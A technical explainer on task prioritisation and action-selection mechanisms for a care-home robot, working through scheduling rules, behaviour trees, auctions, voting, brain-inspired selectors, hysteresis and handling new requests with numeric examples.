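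The second order follows Smith's rule, which W. E. Smith published in the 1950s. The rule ranks tasks by their delay cost divided by their duration, highest first. In their textbook *Elements of Scheduling* (2020), Lenstra and Shmoys prove that no other order has a lower total. The proof swaps neighbouring tasks. If the escort comes just before the water, swapping them finishes the water 20 minutes sooner, which saves 20 × 6 = 120 points, and the escort five minutes later, which adds 5 × 10 = 50. No other task is affected, so the swap saves 70 points. Swapping the escort with the stick saves another 20, and the two swaps together bring the total from 404 to 314. A swap lowers the total whenever a task comes directly before one with a higher ratio, so only an order sorted by ratio can be the best.

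The ratio accounts for opportunity and partly finished work without extra terms. If the robot is already beside the stick and needs only half a minute to deal with it, the stick's ratio rises from 1 to 4, so the robot does that first. If an escort has two minutes left, its ratio is 10 ÷ 2 = 5, so the robot should finish it before fetching water. The DIARC formula would have counted the 18 minutes already walked against the escort.

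Smith's rule assumes that the robot knows all the tasks at the start, that their durations are fixed, and that every minute of delay does the same harm. Lenstra and Shmoys show that, under these conditions, interrupting tasks can't lower the total harm, even if an interruption wastes no time. None of these assumptions fully holds in a care home.

Travel makes the duration of each task depend on the order. Suppose the resident who needs the water lives at the far end of the building, so the robot must drive four extra minutes before it can start anything else. The order water, stick, escort now totals 362 penalty points, and stick, water, escort totals 356. Lenstra and Shmoys leave such cases out because they lead to the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of cities, which is much harder than sorting. When travel is a large part of the work, the robot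 needs a planner that accounts for the whole route.

Delay costs can change with time too. Suppose the medicine can wait ten minutes without harm, after which each minute costs 12 points. If the robot treated the water as costing 12 points a minute from the start, it would bring the water first, for a total of 284. If it picks up the stick first, it brings the water at minute 7, which is still harmless, and the total falls to 274. *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* extends the ratio rule to changing costs that satisfy certain conditions.

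New requests also keep arriving. *On-Line Scheduling to Minimize Average Completion Time Revisited* shows that simple extensions of Smith's rule handle them better, in the worst case, than earlier deterministic methods. The rule is therefore a sensible starting point even when the robot doesn't know what requests will come later.

### When a task has a deadline

Suppose the resident must reach the therapist within 22 minutes to be seen. The escort takes 20, which leaves the robot two minutes beforehand, only enough time for the stick. The best order is now stick, escort, water, at 2 × 2 + 22 × 10 + 27 × 6 = 386 points. The deadline adds 72 points to the best possible total, mostly because the water arrives 22 minutes later. Staff can use that figure to decide whether to ring the therapist and ask for ten more minutes.

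A popular alternative is to sort tasks by deadline alone. Lenstra and Shmoys trace this earliest-due-date rule to Jackson in 1955. It minimizes the greatest lateness of any task. If the water is due at minute 10, the escort at 22 and the stick at 30, the robot does them in that order, and only the escort is late, by three minutes. But the rule gives a minute's lateness the same weight for every task. If being three minutes late loses the appointment, while the medicine could have waited, the robot has put the wrong task first.

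When delay matters equally for every task and every deadline can be met, an exercise in the textbook gives an exact method that builds the order from the end. Among the tasks that could finish last without missing their deadlines, the robot puts the longest one last, then repeats this with the rest. In the care home, the three tasks take 27 minutes together, so the escort would miss its deadline if it went last. Of the other two, the water takes longer, so it goes last. The stick and the escort take 22 minutes together, which just meets the escort's deadline, so the escort goes second and the stick goes first. The method happens to find the best order here even though delay matters more for some tasks than for others.

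When delaying some tasks does more harm than delaying others, finding the best order becomes NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that does it quickly for every long list. For one robot with a short list, the software can check every possible order. Three tasks have six orders, and eight have 40,320.

Smith's rule still partly applies when one task's position is fixed. *An FPTAS of Minimizing Total Weighted Completion Time on Single Machine* (2017) studies a list in which a fixed number of tasks must come before one particular task. In the best order, the tasks before it still follow Smith's rule among themselves, and so do those after it. If that task matters far more than the others, the tasks before it should be the shortest ones available. The same swapping argument works for the escort, since swapping two neighbouring errands that both come after it doesn't change when it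 finishes.

### Learned estimates

A robot rarely knows in advance how long a task will take. It may learn to predict durations from past trips, but errors in those predictions can lead it to put tasks in the wrong order. Ayalon and Cohen (2026), in *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times*, calculated how much worse that order can be. They assume that each task takes between 1 and α times its predicted duration. If one machine sorts its tasks by importance divided by predicted duration, the sum of their completion times, weighted by importance, is at most √α times that of the best order chosen with perfect knowledge. They prove that no other fixed procedure can guarantee a smaller multiple, even one that is given α. If predictions can be too long as well as too short, α is the largest factor of overestimation multiplied by the largest factor of underestimation.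 For a robot whose predictions may be double or half the true duration, α is 4, so the weighted sum is at most twice that of the best order.

Suppose the software has learned from brisk walkers and predicts that the escort will take only eight minutes. The escort's ratio becomes 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25, just above the water's, so the robot escorts the resident first. The walk actually takes 20 minutes, and the total is 404 points instead of 314, an increase of 29%. The true duration is 2.5 times the prediction, and for an error of that size the theorem's upper limit is a 58% increase.

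Ayalon and Cohen assume exact delay costs, which a care-home robot won't have. But another exercise in Lenstra and Shmoys shows that swapping every task's duration with its delay cost, and reversing the order, leaves the total unchanged. So for one robot, the same limit applies when the durations are right and the delay costs are wrong. Rough estimates are therefore good enough for ordinary errands. But the guarantee covers only the total, and one person could still wait far too long even when the total is tolerable. As a mathematical result, it also doesn't establish how large a working robot's prediction errors would be.

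### Weights and strict ranks

Many designs score each task by adding or multiplying its ratings for importance and urgency. The two methods can rank the same tasks differently. In the example in the next table, a visitor who is about to leave wants a newspaper, so the request is very urgent but hardly important.

| Task | Importance | Urgency | Sum | Sum with urgency doubled | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
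| Escort the resident | 8 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 32 |
| Bring the water | 6 | 7 | 13 | 20 | 42 |
| Bring a newspaper | 1 | 10 | 11 | 21 | 10 |

The sum puts the water first. If a programmer measures urgency from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, the sum puts the newspaper first, although nothing in the building has changed. The product keeps the same order, because doubling every urgency doubles every product. However, a task with an urgency of 0 has a product of 0, whatever its importance. The transmission goal in the planetary survey started with an urgency of 0, which did no harm because the robot had four minutes. But a robot that ignores its battery until recharging becomes urgent may no longer be able to reach the charger.

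A strict rank order removes the need to choose weights. The robot compares tasks by category first and considers other factors only to settle ties, so no number of newspaper deliveries can outweigh a fall alarm. A reviewer can read the whole policy as a short list. But if every medical task ranks above every comfort task, the robot will deliver plasters that nobody needs until tomorrow while a resident waits in a cold room for a blanket. If medical tasks keep arriving, she will never get it, a problem known as starvation.

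ICARUS, a software framework modelled on human thinking, moved from a strict ranking of goals to adjustable priorities. *Nomination and Prioritization of Goals in a Cognitive Architecture*, by Choi, describes both versions using a simulated car. In the older version, the programmer wrote a fixed list of goals, with stopping for pedestrians above cruising. In the newer version, the car adopts a goal only when the situation calls for it, and creates a separate goal for each pedestrian in its way. Stopping for a pedestrian has a default priority of 10, avoiding a vehicle 5 and cruising 1. The software lowers these values when the conditions for a goal are only partly met, so a very relevant goal can overtake a barely relevant one with a higher default. Choi compares this to people drinking something that smells bad because they are extremely thirsty.

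If the software multiplies the default by the degree of match, the pedestrian goal drops below a fully matched vehicle goal once its match falls under 0.5. That may be right when the pedestrian is far away. But if the match is low because of a poor sensor reading, the software ranks a real person below the traffic. Choi judged the new version by whether the simulated car behaved sensibly in example scenarios, which doesn't show how often this mistake would happen.

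For the care-home robot, a few strict bands with scores inside each band would combine the advantages of both approaches. The top band would hold any task where someone could be injured within minutes, and the robot could use Smith's rule to order the errands below it. Tasks should be assigned to bands by the present danger rather than by the type of task. For example, delivering a box of plasters would count as an errand until somebody was bleeding.

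### Goals without a common scale

Smith's rule and the scoring methods all require the designer to put a fall, a missed appointment and a late pill on one scale. Beaudoin and Sloman doubt that this is always possible. They describe a committee administrator who opposes any proposal in which he recognises unjustified discrimination, without weighing the discrimination against the proposal's benefits. They argue that he doesn't need to give his norm against discrimination a numerical value, even an infinite or nearly infinite one, because recognising the discrimination is enough to make him act.

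Infinite values would also work badly in a robot. Every trip down a corridor has some tiny chance of injuring somebody, and a tiny chance of an infinite loss is still an infinite expected loss. The robot could never justify moving. It also couldn't prefer a safe route to one a thousand times more dangerous, since both would have the same infinite expected loss. A plain rule, such as never driving off while a resident is leaning on the robot, protects people without these problems.

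Beaudoin and Sloman's other argument against a common scale is that some motives are independent of each other. One goal may serve a person's health and another their friendships, and a score for health cannot be converted into a score for friendship. The person can then rank some pairs of goals but not others, which is called a partial order. Beaudoin and Sloman add that a common scale would make people's preferences transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and they hold that real preferences are not transitive.

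A designer can reply that the robot has to do something. If it regularly leaves a walking stick on the floor for five minutes to save a resident one minute's wait, its software is weighing the risk of a fall against the wait, even if nobody wrote the weights down. Writing them down at least allows a nurse to object. A robot that chooses consistently does need some kind of scale, but it doesn't follow that any particular scale is right. Assigning 1,000 points to a fall is a moral judgement that measurements can't settle, and it becomes harder to make when the harm and the benefit go to different people.

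Intransitive preferences are a poor model for a robot, though they may describe people accurately. Lenstra and Shmoys note that sorting tasks by preference requires an order that is transitive and covers every pair. A rule can look reasonable and still break this condition. For example, a robot might take the task with the earlier deadline, unless the two deadlines are within five minutes of each other, and then take the more important task.

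| Task | Due in | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | 3 |
| B | 14 minutes | 5 |
| C | 18 minutes | 7 |

B beats A and C beats B because the deadlines in each pair are close, so importance decides. But A beats C because their deadlines are eight minutes apart, so the earlier deadline decides. Whichever task the robot is doing, another one beats it, so a robot that keeps comparing its current task with the alternatives may keep switching among all three. Giving every task a single score before comparing any of them removes the cycle. If the staff can't agree on how to score two tasks, the designer can leave that pair unranked and have the robot ask a nurse, with a fixed default in case nobody answers.

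## Choosing the mechanism that picks one activity

Once the robot has ranked its tasks, its software has to use that ranking to select one activity and hold the others back. Some designs fix the order of activities in advance. Others let the activities compete again several times a second, which makes the robot more flexible but more likely to switch too often.

### Fixed layers and state machines

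*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* builds the priority order into the robot's wiring. Each layer consists of small modules that read messages from input wires and write messages to output wires. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and the one above makes it explore. A higher layer takes over by suppression, replacing a message on a lower layer's wire with its own. When the higher layer stops sending, the lower layer's messages get through again.

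Prescott and Redgrave note in *Layered control architectures* that the modules often run on separate processors and that no layer has a central controller. If the exploring layer fails, the robot can still avoid walls. Engineers can also get the lowest layer working before adding anything above it.

The drawback is that the priority order can't change while the robot is running, as Towle and Nicolescu point out in *Fusing Multiple Sensors Through Behaviors With the Distributed Architecture*. If recharging ranks above escorting, a low battery always interrupts an escort, even one that is ten metres from its destination. If it ranks below, the robot may run out of power in the corridor. The layer that prevents collisions also needs to be able to silence the errand layer, but if the layers are badly connected, the errand layer could silence it instead.

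A state machine gives each activity a state and lists the events that move the robot from one state to another. For example, a fall alarm moves the robot from "escorting" to "answering alarm". An assessor can trace every possible path on paper. State machines suit procedures with a natural order, such as docking at a charger, where the robot approaches, lines up, connects and charges.

A state machine is less suited to choosing among many activities. Towle and Nicolescu object that the programmer has to specify every transition and that the robot can't pursue several goals at once. The care-home robot's six activities have 6 × 5 = 30 possible transitions, and a seventh activity adds 12 more. If the programmer forgets the transition from "answering a question about lunch" to "answering alarm", no error message appears, and the robot keeps answering the question when an alarm goes off.

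### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree lists the activities in order of priority and rechecks the list many times a second. The top level for the care-home robot might be:

1. If a fall alarm is active, respond to it.
2. If the battery is below 15%, recharge.
3. If an escort is under way, continue it.
4. If an errand is waiting, do it.
5. Otherwise, park.

At each check, called a tick, the program tries the branches in order from the top. Each branch returns success, failure or "still running". A branch fails immediately if its condition is false, and the program stops at the first branch that doesn't fail. The errand branch runs its steps in sequence: drive to the kitchen, take the glass, drive to the resident, hand it over. If a fall alarm arrives while the robot is in the kitchen, the next tick stops at the first branch and the errand halts. The designer doesn't have to write a transition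 from every activity to the alarm, and adding an activity requires only one new branch.

A tree can make the robot switch repeatedly between tasks when a reading hovers around a limit. If the battery reading wavers between 14% and 15%, for example, the robot may turn towards the charger and back several times. The usual fix is to set two limits, so that charging starts below 15% and continues until 80%. A tree also can't compare one branch with another, so an errand that has become very urgent still waits behind an escort task that isn't urgent, unless the designer gives the urgent errand its own condition higher in the tree. Some trees include branches with memory, which resume at the step they had reached without rechecking earlier ones. This avoids repeated work, but an assessor should check that no such branch can make the robot miss an alarm.

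Edmund, a control system described in Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, works similarly. In each cycle, it checks a short list of top-level drives in priority order and carries out one small action for the highest one whose trigger is true. Edmund keeps each drive's place in its plan until the current part ends, unlike a tree that rechecks every branch from the top. It can also skip a drive for a few cycles after that drive has acted, so that an intermittent duty such as looking around doesn't block lower-priority drives.

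### Competition between scored activities

In a winner-take-all competition, each activity computes a score, and the one with the highest score takes sole control. One way to build this is to connect every activity to all the others and have it switch off when it detects a higher score. Six activities then need 30 connections, and twenty need 380. A central selector needs only two connections per activity, one in and one out, or 40 for twenty activities. Prescott, in *Evolution of Action Selection Mechanisms*, suggests that a specialised selector like this may also let designers add or remove activities with less risk of disrupting the rest of the system.

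Towle and Nicolescu hold a separate competition for each actuator, in the form of an auction. The wheels, the gripper and the camera each have an auctioneer. In every cycle, the activities that need the wheels send their measurements to the wheels' auctioneer, which computes an activation level for each and gives the wheels to the highest. An activity that needs only the camera can run at the same time. The contribution of distance is:

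contribution = 1 − (distance to this goal ÷ longest distance among the bidders)

An activity's activation level is the average of all its contributions. The contribution from a deadline stays nearly flat until about a fifth of the time remains, then climbs steeply.

With this formula, adding an activity that cannot win can change which of the others does. Suppose the robot scores errands on distance and on how far it must turn, two measures used in the earlier version of the design. The glass of water is 10 metres away and needs a 90° turn. The walking stick is 20 metres away and needs a 30° turn. The water gets (0.5 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.25 and the stick gets (0 + 0.67) ÷ 2 = 0.33, so the robot goes for the stick. Now the charger, 20 metres behind the robot, joins the auction. It scores 0, but its 180° turn becomes the new maximum. The water rises to (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.5 and the stick only to (0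 + 0.83) ÷ 2 = 0.42, so the robot goes for the water instead. Scoring every activity against a fixed maximum, such as the length of the building, prevents this.

Towle and Nicolescu ran nine tests in simulation and five on a Segway robot in university corridors. The Segway had to visit three coloured targets at known places and face a green one whose location it didn't know. Without deadlines, it went to the nearest target first and faced the green one when it came into view. In one test, a target with a deadline appeared after four minutes, and the robot broke off its current trip to reach it. When the software calculated that the robot couldn't meet a deadline, it dropped the task. That is acceptable for coloured targets, but a robot carrying medicine would have to tell someone that it had dropped the delivery.

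The robot completed every achievable task, but it sometimes wavered between targets. In the first simulations, it switched repeatedly between two targets because the software counted distance three times, once as a straight line and once along each axis. Counting distance only once stopped the switching. On the Segway, a noisy colour tracker caused more switching. In Towle and Nicolescu's earlier simulations, a detour round a wall brought the robot almost equally close to both targets, and it wavered between them even though one was much more urgent. They add that the robot might have gone to the less urgent target first if it had come very near it. They ran no other mechanism on the same tasks, so the trials show that an auction can run a real robot, but not that it does so better than a priority list.

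### Spreading activation

In the late 1980s, Pattie Maes designed a network that produces sequences of actions without a written plan. Each behaviour lists the conditions it needs and the conditions it brings about. Goals send "activation energy" to the behaviours that would achieve them, and the current situation sends energy to behaviours whose conditions already hold. A behaviour that can't yet run passes energy back to those that could make its conditions true, and one that can run passes energy forward to those it would enable. Behaviours also drain energy from others that would undo their conditions. The behaviour with the most energy runs, provided its conditions hold and its energy is above a threshold.

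In the care home, "hand over the glass" can't run while the gripper is empty, so it passes energy to "pick up the glass", which passes energy to "drive to the kitchen". The robot drives first because driving is the only one of the three it can do immediately.

Tyrrell's doctoral thesis, *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (1993), finds that this energy is very hard to divide fairly. Suppose the recharging goal divides its energy equally among the behaviours that could achieve it. In a building with two chargers, each charging behaviour gets half as much as it would with one, so the second charger makes the robot less likely to recharge. If the goal instead gives each behaviour the full amount, a step that leads to both chargers collects the energy twice. Tyrrell concludes that no rule for dividing the energy keeps the competition balanced in all circumstances.

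The network has other weaknesses. The winning behaviour's energy drops to zero after it acts, so nothing encourages the robot to continue what it has started. Its sensors give only yes-or-no readings, so it can't distinguish a battery at 14% from one at 4%. Towle and Nicolescu add that the designer must identify every pair of behaviours that conflict and link them by hand.

### Blending and voting

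The simplest form of command fusion averages the commands of several behaviours. Suppose the walking stick lies in the middle of the corridor. One behaviour recommends steering 30° to the left of it because there is more space there, and another recommends 30° to the right because the physiotherapy room is on that side. Either command would get the robot past the stick, but their average is 0°, which would steer the robot straight into it.

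Voting avoids this particular mistake. Each behaviour rates every available direction, and the software adds up the ratings and takes the best.

| Direction | Rating for progress | Rating for avoiding the stick | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° left | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Straight ahead | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 30° right | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

But voting can still choose a useless compromise between whole tasks. Suppose the robot can go to the kitchen, go to the physiotherapy room or wait halfway between them. The water task gives these options scores of 1, 0 and 0.6, because waiting keeps the robot close to the kitchen. The escort task gives them 0, 1 and 0.6, because waiting also keeps it close to the physiotherapy room. Waiting wins with a total of 1.2 against 1 for each of the others, so the robot stands in the corridor while both tasks become late.

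A compromise is good when one action advances two goals. Tyrrell gives the example of an animal near a hazard, with food to the west. A mechanism that first picks the most pressing need, escaping the hazard, sends the animal south, directly away from the hazard. A mechanism that considers how each action would affect every need sends it west, which takes it both away from the hazard and closer to the food. Once the care-home robot has decided to fetch the water, it can use the second method to choose a route to the kitchen that passes the walking stick.

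### Tests on a simulated animal

Tyrrell compared five mechanisms in a simulation of a small animal that had to find food and water, avoid predators, keep clean, get home by dark and find mates. The score was the number of times the animal mated before it died. Each mechanism ran about 1,650 times in each of four worlds, a standard one and three with altered perception, navigation or movement. Tyrrell fixed small faults in each design without changing its central ideas, and spent roughly equal time adjusting each one's settings.

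| Mechanism | How it chooses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Rosenblatt and Payton | Combines the preferences of all needs, then picks one action | 8.31 |
| Drives | The need with the highest score takes control | 6.23 |
| Hierarchical decision structure | One winner at each level, from general need to specific action | 6.11 |
| Lorenz | Pressure builds up behind each need and drains when the animal acts | 2.71 |
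| Maes | Energy spreads between behaviours | 0.25 |

The difference between drives and the hierarchy is too small to be meaningful. The winning mechanism's lead over both is much larger than chance would produce, but it almost disappears in the world with altered perception, where the three scored 3.61, 3.29 and 3.48. Combining everything the animal perceives probably helps less when its perception is poor.

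The results also depended heavily on how Tyrrell implemented each design. The winner extends a network that Rosenblatt and Payton designed for robots. In its basic form, this network scored zero in every run because it didn't favour acting on something within reach over travelling towards something else. Tyrrell's additions included penalties for delay and uncertainty. The results are therefore strong evidence about particular faults, such as those in Maes's network, but weaker evidence about whole families of mechanisms. Tyrrell also left out layered designs like Brooks's, which he considered too loosely defined to test.

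Bryson later tested Edmund's priority list in the same four worlds. Fleeing came first on the list, then mating, getting home in the evening, looking around, feeding and sleeping. Bryson also tried both designs with much less food.

| World | Edmund | Tyrrell's best | Edmund, scarce food | Tyrrell's best, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered perception | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
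| Altered navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Altered movement | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

Edmund won clearly in three worlds and lost clearly in the fourth. With ordinary food, it averaged 8.51 over all four worlds, against 8.31, a difference that Bryson reports as not statistically significant. With scarce food, its advantage was much larger, at about 8.3 against 6.1.

Some of Edmund's lead may come from tuning. Tyrrell had tuned his mechanism by hand, while Bryson tried random values for six thresholds in 4,400 runs and retested the best sets. This raised the average score by 25%, which is more than Edmund's lead in any of the three worlds it won with ordinary food. Simplicity is a sounder reason to prefer the priority list. It had 26 thresholds to set, few enough for someone who has to approve a robot to check individually, compared with 264 weights in Tyrrell's network.

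Bryson's corrections show what can go wrong with a priority list. The animal often froze when it saw a predator, and cats killed it, so Bryson blocked freezing when a cat was near. Other faults had no such fix. For example, the animal often perceived predators that weren't there. It kept abandoning its other activities if it took every sighting seriously, and it died early if it took too few seriously. A robot with an unreliable fall detector faces the same problem, whichever mechanism it uses.

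The score is a poor guide for a care home because it can reward recklessness. Bryson's first program only pursued mates and lived less than half a day on average, yet it scored just over 2, about eight times as much as Maes's network. A test that counted only a robot's completed errands would have the same flaw.

### A selector modelled on the brain

The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brains of humans and other vertebrates. Many neuroscientists think that they settle conflicts between possible actions. Kevin Gurney, Tony Prescott and Peter Redgrave built a computer model of them, and Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, tested it on a robot. They set four requirements for a good selector:

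1. Other things being equal, the action with the strongest support wins.
2. Only one action runs at a time, with full use of the body and no interference from the losers.
3. A slight lead is enough to settle the competition quickly and completely.
4. The winner can stay in control with less support than it needed to win.

The model treats every action as blocked until something releases it. Each action sends in its salience, a number that combines what the robot senses with its internal needs. The output of the basal ganglia continuously inhibits all the actions. A strong salience signal reduces the inhibition on its own action, while a more diffuse signal maintains or increases it on the others. How far an action's gate opens depends on the inhibition that remains:

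gate = 1 − (inhibition on this action ÷ inhibition when nothing is competing)

Each action's gate value is limited to between 0 and 1. With no inhibition, the gate is fully open. When inhibition is at half its resting level, the gate is half open and the action runs at half strength. The robot multiplies each action's motor commands by its gate value and adds up the results. With clean selection, one gate is at 1 and the others are at 0. Otherwise, the robot blends actions, even if the designer didn't intend it to.

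The test robot was a small tabletop machine with a gripper, in a walled arena containing foil-covered cylinders. It was meant to behave like a hungry rat in an unfamiliar place, first keeping to the walls, then fetching a cylinder and leaving it in a lit corner. Its simulated fear fell over time while its simulated hunger rose. Each trial lasted two minutes and counted as a success if the robot completed both stages.

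Prescott and colleagues varied a setting representing dopamine, a chemical that regulates how readily the basal ganglia release actions. With the setting between 0.20 and 0.28, all 30 trials succeeded, and one action had clean control in about 90% of time steps.

With less dopamine, the gates didn't open fully. At dopamine levels of 0.12 and below, the robot moved slowly. At 0.03, it stood still for an average of 38 seconds per trial, compared with 2 seconds at the normal settings, although it had reason to move. Actions also ended too soon. In 80% of trials at 0.12, the robot failed to raise its arm after reaching for a cylinder, detected the lowered arm as an obstacle, and circled slowly until time ran out.

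With more dopamine, movements from the losing actions mixed with the winner's. At dopamine levels of 0.31 and above, the robot sometimes had difficulty following walls or grasping cylinders. More than half the trials failed at 0.40 and 0.43, and all of them failed at 0.46. In the trials that succeeded at 0.40 and 0.43, the robot took an average of 21.3 stretches of activity to do a job that needs seven. Mixing a little of the cylinder search into wall-following pulled the robot off the wall, and once it lost contact, it switched activity. When the experimenters added a filter that gave the winner full control and the losers none, the average dropped to 9.2.

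Whether an unsuitable setting caused a failure also depended on how strong the robot's needs were. With the setting at 0.15, the robot failed when it found a cylinder early, while its hunger was still low, and succeeded when it found one later. At 0.40 and 0.43 the pattern reversed, and the robot tended to fail when it found a cylinder late. A selector that works when demands are weak could therefore fail when several strong ones compete, so an assessor needs to test it under both conditions. The trials used one arena and five simple actions, so the figures won't transfer to a larger robot.

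### Dithering and hysteresis

Dithering, or goal oscillation, occurs when the robot switches activities so often that it finishes none. Suppose the water scores 5.0 and the walking stick 4.9, each estimate varies by 0.2, and the robot compares them every two seconds. It may reverse direction dozens of times before reaching either. Scheutz, in *Affective Action Selection and Behavior Arbitration for Autonomous Robots*, points out that all the competing activities might have finished if each had kept control a little longer.

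One option is to give each activity a fixed turn. Humphrys argues against this kind of time-sharing because control "should switch for a reason," whereas fixed turns can interrupt an unfinished activity and start one that is irrelevant to the situation.

The alternative is hysteresis, a built-in advantage for the current activity. Designers have added it in several ways:

- Prescott and colleagues let the selected action raise its own salience, and feedback in the brain model strengthens it further. In simulations of the model without the robot, a rival sometimes needed 176% of the current action's salience to displace it.
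- Scheutz uses a "persistence" value that jumps up at each switch and then decays. Until it has decayed far enough, the robot doesn't switch, even if a rival scores higher. Scheutz had tried this on a robot only in a few unsystematic experiments.
- Krichmar (2013), in *A neurorobotic platform to test the influence of neuromodulatory signaling*, uses an absolute threshold. The most active behaviour takes over only if its activity exceeds 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise the old behaviour continues. He chose the threshold so that the robot would select a new action four or five times a minute.
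- Tyrrell made some scores rise as the animal approached its goal. In the first version of the drives mechanism, the urge to mate had a fixed strength of 0.80, and the animal often abandoned an approach halfway. In the second, it ranged from 0.30 with no mate in sight to 0.92 with a willing mate beside it. The dithering stopped.

These methods fail in different ways. An absolute threshold doesn't account for how useful the current activity still is. If the robot is wandering with an activity of 0.1 and a useful errand reaches 0.6, the robot keeps wandering. Requiring a large percentage advantage can block urgent requests. If a rival must reach 176% of the current score, it needs 8.8 to interrupt an escort that scores 5, and an urgent request might score only 8. A score that rises with progress works well near the goal but gives little protection against switching at the start, when the robot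 is equally far from both destinations.

### When a switch is worth its cost

Tyrrell's explanation for persistence suggests that it is better to base the hysteresis margin on how much is lost by switching. An animal should keep drinking for a while after food has become its greater need, because it can neither eat nor drink while walking to the food.

Suppose the current activity gains *g* units a minute and a rival would gain *h*. The rival's advantage should last *T* minutes, and changing over and back costs *C* units in total. If the robot stays, it gains *g* × *T*. If it switches, it gains *h* × *T* − *C*. Switching is better when the second figure is larger, which means when:

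(*h* − *g*) × *T* > *C*

Suppose the robot is collecting cups when somebody asks it to hand out newspapers, which is worth 2 units a minute more. The robot loses 6 units by driving over and back, so it should switch only if the advantage lasts more than 3 minutes. If the advantage lasts 5 minutes, the robot gains an extra 2 × 5 = 10 units and comes out 4 ahead. If it lasts 2 minutes, the robot gains only 4 extra units and ends up 2 behind.

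The robot has to count the return trip when it calculates whether to switch tasks. Suppose each trip subtracts 3 units and the two-minute advantage adds 4. If the robot counts only the outward trip, it calculates a gain of 1 unit and switches, but loses 2. If it doesn't need to return because another robot has taken over the cups, only the outward trip counts and switching gains 1 unit.

No fixed margin suits every case, because the lead a competing task needs depends on how long its advantage will last. Dividing both sides of the rule by *T* gives that lead as *C* ÷ *T* units a minute. If *C* is 6, the task needs a lead of 1.2 units a minute when the advantage lasts 5 minutes and 3 when it lasts 2. A robot in a busy building should persist more with ordinary errands, since the next interruption is likely to cut any advantage short.

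*T* is the hardest quantity to estimate. This period ends when the rival task is finished, when it is too late to do it, or when something else interrupts. The robot can use an average from its own records. If half of all such opportunities last 5 minutes and half last 1 minute, the average is 3 minutes, at which switching only breaks even in this example. When the estimate is that close to breaking even, staying is the safer choice because switching brings a certain loss and a doubtful gain.

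Some activities don't produce value steadily. An escort, for example, is worth little until the resident arrives. For these activities, the designer can use the harm-from-delay values from the priority calculation to compare the total harm under each choice, including any harm from switching. The rule is for ordinary errands and shouldn't decide whether the robot stops for a person in its path or leaves a frail resident in a corridor. It works with any mechanism that compares scores, and the designer can also use it to check a language model's choices.

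### Matching the mechanism to the circumstances

Most robots need more than one of these mechanisms. Bryson's *Cross paradigm analysis of autonomous agent architecture* concludes that a system capable of both complex tasks and quick reactions needs an explicit way to order its actions and a separate, parallel process that monitors its surroundings. For the care-home robot, a behaviour tree could put emergencies first and a nearly empty battery second. A scored competition with the switching rule could then choose among the errands in the lowest active branch. Voting could steer the robot once it has chosen, and a state machine could handle docking, while the safety layer stays outside all of these mechanisms.

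| Circumstances | Mechanism | What an assessor should check |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reactions that must continue if higher software fails | Fixed layers with suppression | Whether any higher layer can silence collision avoidance |
| A procedure with a fixed order, such as docking | State machine | Whether every state has a transition for an alarm |
| A clear order of priority that staff must be able to read and approve | Behaviour tree | Flickering conditions, and branches with memory that delay an alarm |
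| Several errands of similar rank whose value changes during the day | Winner-take-all on scores, with the switching rule | Near-ties, noisy estimates and missing changeover costs |
| Activities that need different parts of the body | A separate auction for each actuator | Measures counted twice, and scores that change when an irrelevant task joins |
| Sequences too varied to write out, in a setting where mistakes do no harm | Spreading activation | Whether goals with more possible routes gain or lose an unfair amount of energy |
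| Several preferences about direction or speed within one activity | Voting | Whether a compromise serves any of the goals |
| Commands that remain safe at every value between them | Averaging | Obstacles that lie between two good directions |
| Many actions sharing one body, with strengths that vary widely | Central selector that blocks everything by default | Slow or distorted movement when demands are very weak or very strong |

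## Handling a new request while a task is under way

The care-home robot is halfway down the corridor with the resident when the nurse asks for the glass of water. Suppose the attention filter lets the request through and the robot scores it against the escort task. The robot then has to decide what to do with the request and whether it can interrupt its current step.

### Four responses to a request

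Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *CIRRA*, describe software for household robots that receive new instructions during a task. The software chooses whether the robot should do the new task now and return to the old one later, queue the new task, merge its steps into the current work, or ask what the person means.

The robot should usually respond to a fall alarm first, but it can queue a visitor's request for a newspaper. If it is already in the kitchen for the water and a cook asks it to bring napkins too, it can save a second trip by combining the two jobs. If a nurse asks for a resident's usual cup and the robot knows of three cups, it should ask which one the nurse means.

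Asking is often the best of the four options. Suppose a question takes five seconds and fetching the wrong cup wastes four minutes. If the robot's guess is right nine times in ten, guessing wastes an average of 0.1 × 240 = 24 seconds, compared with five for asking. The robot would have to be about 98% sure before guessing was quicker. This calculation treats a nurse's time as equal to the robot's, which may be wrong if the nurse has to answer thirty questions an hour.

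The right response to a new request depends on where the robot is and what it plans to do next, as well as on the wording. One test instruction, "Switch off the bedside lamp too while you're in there", goes to a robot already working in the bedroom, which should merge the job into its current task. The same robot should queue a similar request about a fan in the bathroom. A program that reads only the sentence can't reliably tell the two cases apart.

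### When a step can stop

If the robot is going to change its plan, it needs to know when the current step can give way. Zhang and colleagues assign each step one of three modes. Some steps can stop at once, because halting never leaves an object in a hazardous state. Others can stop at the next safe point, a stable moment between stages. An uninterruptible step has to finish, because the robot is holding something in a precarious position throughout. These are some of the steps they gave a humanoid robot:

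| Step | When it can stop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a table | At once | Walking can stop anywhere |
| Put a block into a basket | At once | Halting does no harm |
| Put a block into a drawer | Next safe point | Stable after opening the drawer, after placing the block and after closing the drawer |
| Stack cubes | Next safe point | Stable each time the hand releases a cube |
| Push a ball into a can held in the other hand | Only when finished | Letting go would drop the can or the ball |
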